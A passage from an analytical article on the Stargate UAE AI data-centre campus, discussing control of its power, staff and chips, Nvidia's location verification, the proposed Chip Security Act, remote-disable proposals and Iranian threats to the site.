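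| Building | Khazna is building it; guards' employer unknown | Anyone who can open the servers | Anyone who can open the servers | Khazna, the UAE authorities, or Iran by attack |
| Power | State-backed utilities; exact supply of the first 200 MW unknown | Nobody, through power alone | Nobody, through power alone | The utilities, the UAE authorities, or Iran by attack |
| Staff | OpenAI and Oracle named as operators; numbers, nationalities and vetting unknown | Administrators and technicians with access | The same people | The same people |
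| Keys | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chips | Nvidia; owner of each batch unknown | Someone who defeats the hardware's protection, or in principle Nvidia | The same | The United States or Nvidia, by stopping supplies; a remote switch is not known to exist |

A guest state should most want to fill in the row for keys, because control of the keys determines whether an order to the operator would produce readable files. It is also not public whether the halls will use confidential computing to protect prompts.

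The UAE has influence over staff even when a campus is American-operated. A report cited by Just Security estimates that only about 15% of the country's AI workforce was educated there, and the labour market depends on migrants. Many of the people who maintain the machines will probably need Emirati residence permits. Even if an American employer thoroughly vets an engineer from India or Egypt, it may be unable to protect him from a threat to deport his family.

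The UAE could also use the electricity supply as leverage, and the campus is so large that it would be hard to tell whether a power cut was meant as pressure or forced by a real shortage. At its full load of 5 GW, the campus would consume about 44 terawatt-hours a year, equal to a quarter of what the whole country used in 2025. The state-backed companies Taqa and Ewec are building a 1-GW gas plant to supply data centres, and other projects will add solar power and batteries. But if a war damaged power stations, the government might really have to choose between supplying the campus and keeping homes air-conditioned.

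### Finding a chip by timing its replies

The United States wants to know whether chips sold to the Gulf stay there. In one method, a computer at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. At the speed of light in optical fibre, a reply after 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres of cable away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, would need at least 60 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

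A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner. The weak point is the chip's secret key, because someone who extracted it could leave a small device in Abu Dhabi to answer for a chip in China. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from other processors.

Equipment along the route also adds delay. An error of 0.32 milliseconds shifts the estimate by 32 kilometres, or about 20 miles. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers 20 miles about the best achievable accuracy, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily good enough to tell Abu Dhabi from Shenzhen, but it would not reveal that someone had taken a server to a police laboratory across the city, which a guest state would want to know.

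On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. A small program on each server sends technical data to Nvidia's cloud. On the two newest generations of chips it can also check cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian report. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system uses communication delays to check whether a chip is where it should be.

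Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not given a start date for the software requirement or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed any penalties. The policy probably covers Core42, which rents out computing power and is based outside the United States. It may not cover servers that Oracle runs at Stargate UAE, because Oracle is American.

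This is a company's policy, and as of early December 2026 no American law required location checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would change that by having the Commerce Department require a means of tracking exported chips or keeping an inventory of them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

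The requirement may be mild. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a House committee's version from March, which gave the department up to a year and accepted periodic inspections in place of electronic checks. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that inspectors who come on a predictable date will find only what the owner wants them to. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason.

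The chip industry's trade association called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the demands, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing and Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

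### Proposals to switch chips off remotely

Locating a chip does not disable it. In 2025 Foster also proposed that chips should not start without a valid export licence. In 2024 RAND described a similar method called offline licensing. The chip contains a counter and needs a current digital licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down unless the owner obtains a new one.

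Such a system needs no constant network connection, so cutting the cable would not defeat it. Suppose licences lasted 90 days and their expiry dates were spread evenly. If the United States stopped renewing them, a third of the chips would stop working within a month and all of them within three. Nobody would have to enter the building or persuade the operator's staff to cooperate.

The published descriptions of the Chip Security Act cover tracking and verification, but not a requirement to build a kill switch. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could abuse them. A few days earlier, China had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors, and neither side published proof.

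A host would have understandable reasons to object. The UAE would provide the land and power and pay for much of the equipment, but an official in Washington could shut that equipment down over a dispute about oil or a vote at the United Nations. The signing key would also be a target. If Iran stole it or jammed the renewal system, it might be able to shut down the campus without a drone strike. Tracking poses a similar but smaller risk, because a list of where a country's AI chips are, and how many work, would be useful to anyone planning an attack.

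Remote disabling could help a guest by making seizure less valuable to the host, since seized machines would stop working after a few weeks. But it would not protect the files on them, and C could also use it to deny service to the guest.

The United States already has slower ways to do this. It can let G42's exemption lapse, refuse export licences for replacement parts, or impose sanctions that stop American companies from supplying software and repairs. A hardware switch would differ mainly by acting faster and reaching chips already delivered.

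### Is American leverage enough?

Supporters of the Gulf projects think these means are strong enough. The campus can't grow without American chips, the American operators can watch how customers use the chips, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the UAE was "not hedging." G42 has given up its Huawei equipment, and the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. If the UAE diverted a shipment, it would risk all of this for whatever it gained from the chips.

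Some supporters think further controls would do harm. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts to avoid the rules. He fears the same will happen with AI, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. The satellite case is a fair warning, but sales inside China are a poor guide to whether Gulf buyers would accept Huawei's chips in place of Nvidia's.

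In July, Just Security criticised the new rule, arguing that lifting the licence conditions could let Chinese companies use American chips remotely. The November rule has since addressed part of this concern. Just Security also warned that the US government would see less of what happened in the Gulf and have less authority to protect model weights there. It found that the UAE had made no new security commitments in return, and noted that Sheikh Tahnoon had paid half a billion dollars for a share in a cryptocurrency company that relatives of Trump and of his Middle East envoy had started.

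Critics in Congress want controls that do not depend on the administration's goodwill. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for tagging every chip that leaves the United States. After the Democrats won control of Congress in November, their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said he would work to keep the chip measures in the defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

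The United States also depends on the UAE. The UAE has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Microsoft has invested in G42. EnterpriseAM argues that these ties give Washington an incentive to keep supplying chips. If a large share of American AI services ran in Abu Dhabi, a US threat to stop supplying the site would be less credible because American companies would suffer too.

Gulf officials describe the same machines as their own. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, wants data centres protected as "sovereign assets", with controls on every vendor that has remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). The advice is sensible, but at Stargate UAE those vendors would include the American operators. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, calls advanced open models "essential", according to *UAE's G42 joins Open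 Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026). Anyone can download an open model's weights, so nobody needs to steal them and a foreign government cannot take them back.

The supporters' argument is strongest for large-scale smuggling. Moving thousands of servers to China would take many people and leave gaps that inspectors could find, and the UAE would lose far more than it gained. The argument is weaker for copying, because although the loss L is very large for the UAE, the chance p that anyone would notice a copied disk may be small. The leverage also belongs to the United States. If the UAE read the case files of a small African state that rented space on the campus, that state would have no chips to withhold, and Washington might decide that the matter was not worth a dispute with an ally.

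### Iran's threats and the revised plan

In April 2026, a month after drones hit Amazon's data centres, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. It included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the map showed the right location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. In July the ceasefire collapsed, and Iranian missiles again hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned that AI facilities across the region could be targets if fighting resumed.

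Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the plan. The first phase would go ahead with some extra protection, while the rest would probably become a network of smaller sites around the country, some of them underground. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. If they also kept military work out of the other halls, civilian customers would have a better legal claim to protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

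The new layout would cost more because each site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Training a large model also works best when the chips are close together. Just Security estimated the effect of the war on a new Emirati data centre by assuming a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. On those assumptions, building in the UAE would probably earn less than building in the United States.

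Spreading the servers across several sites would limit what a single strike could destroy, but all the sites would still be under Emirati law and probably within range of Iranian weapons. They would also need more guards and technicians, and the planned interceptors and jamming equipment would presumably bring Emirati soldiers close to the data halls.
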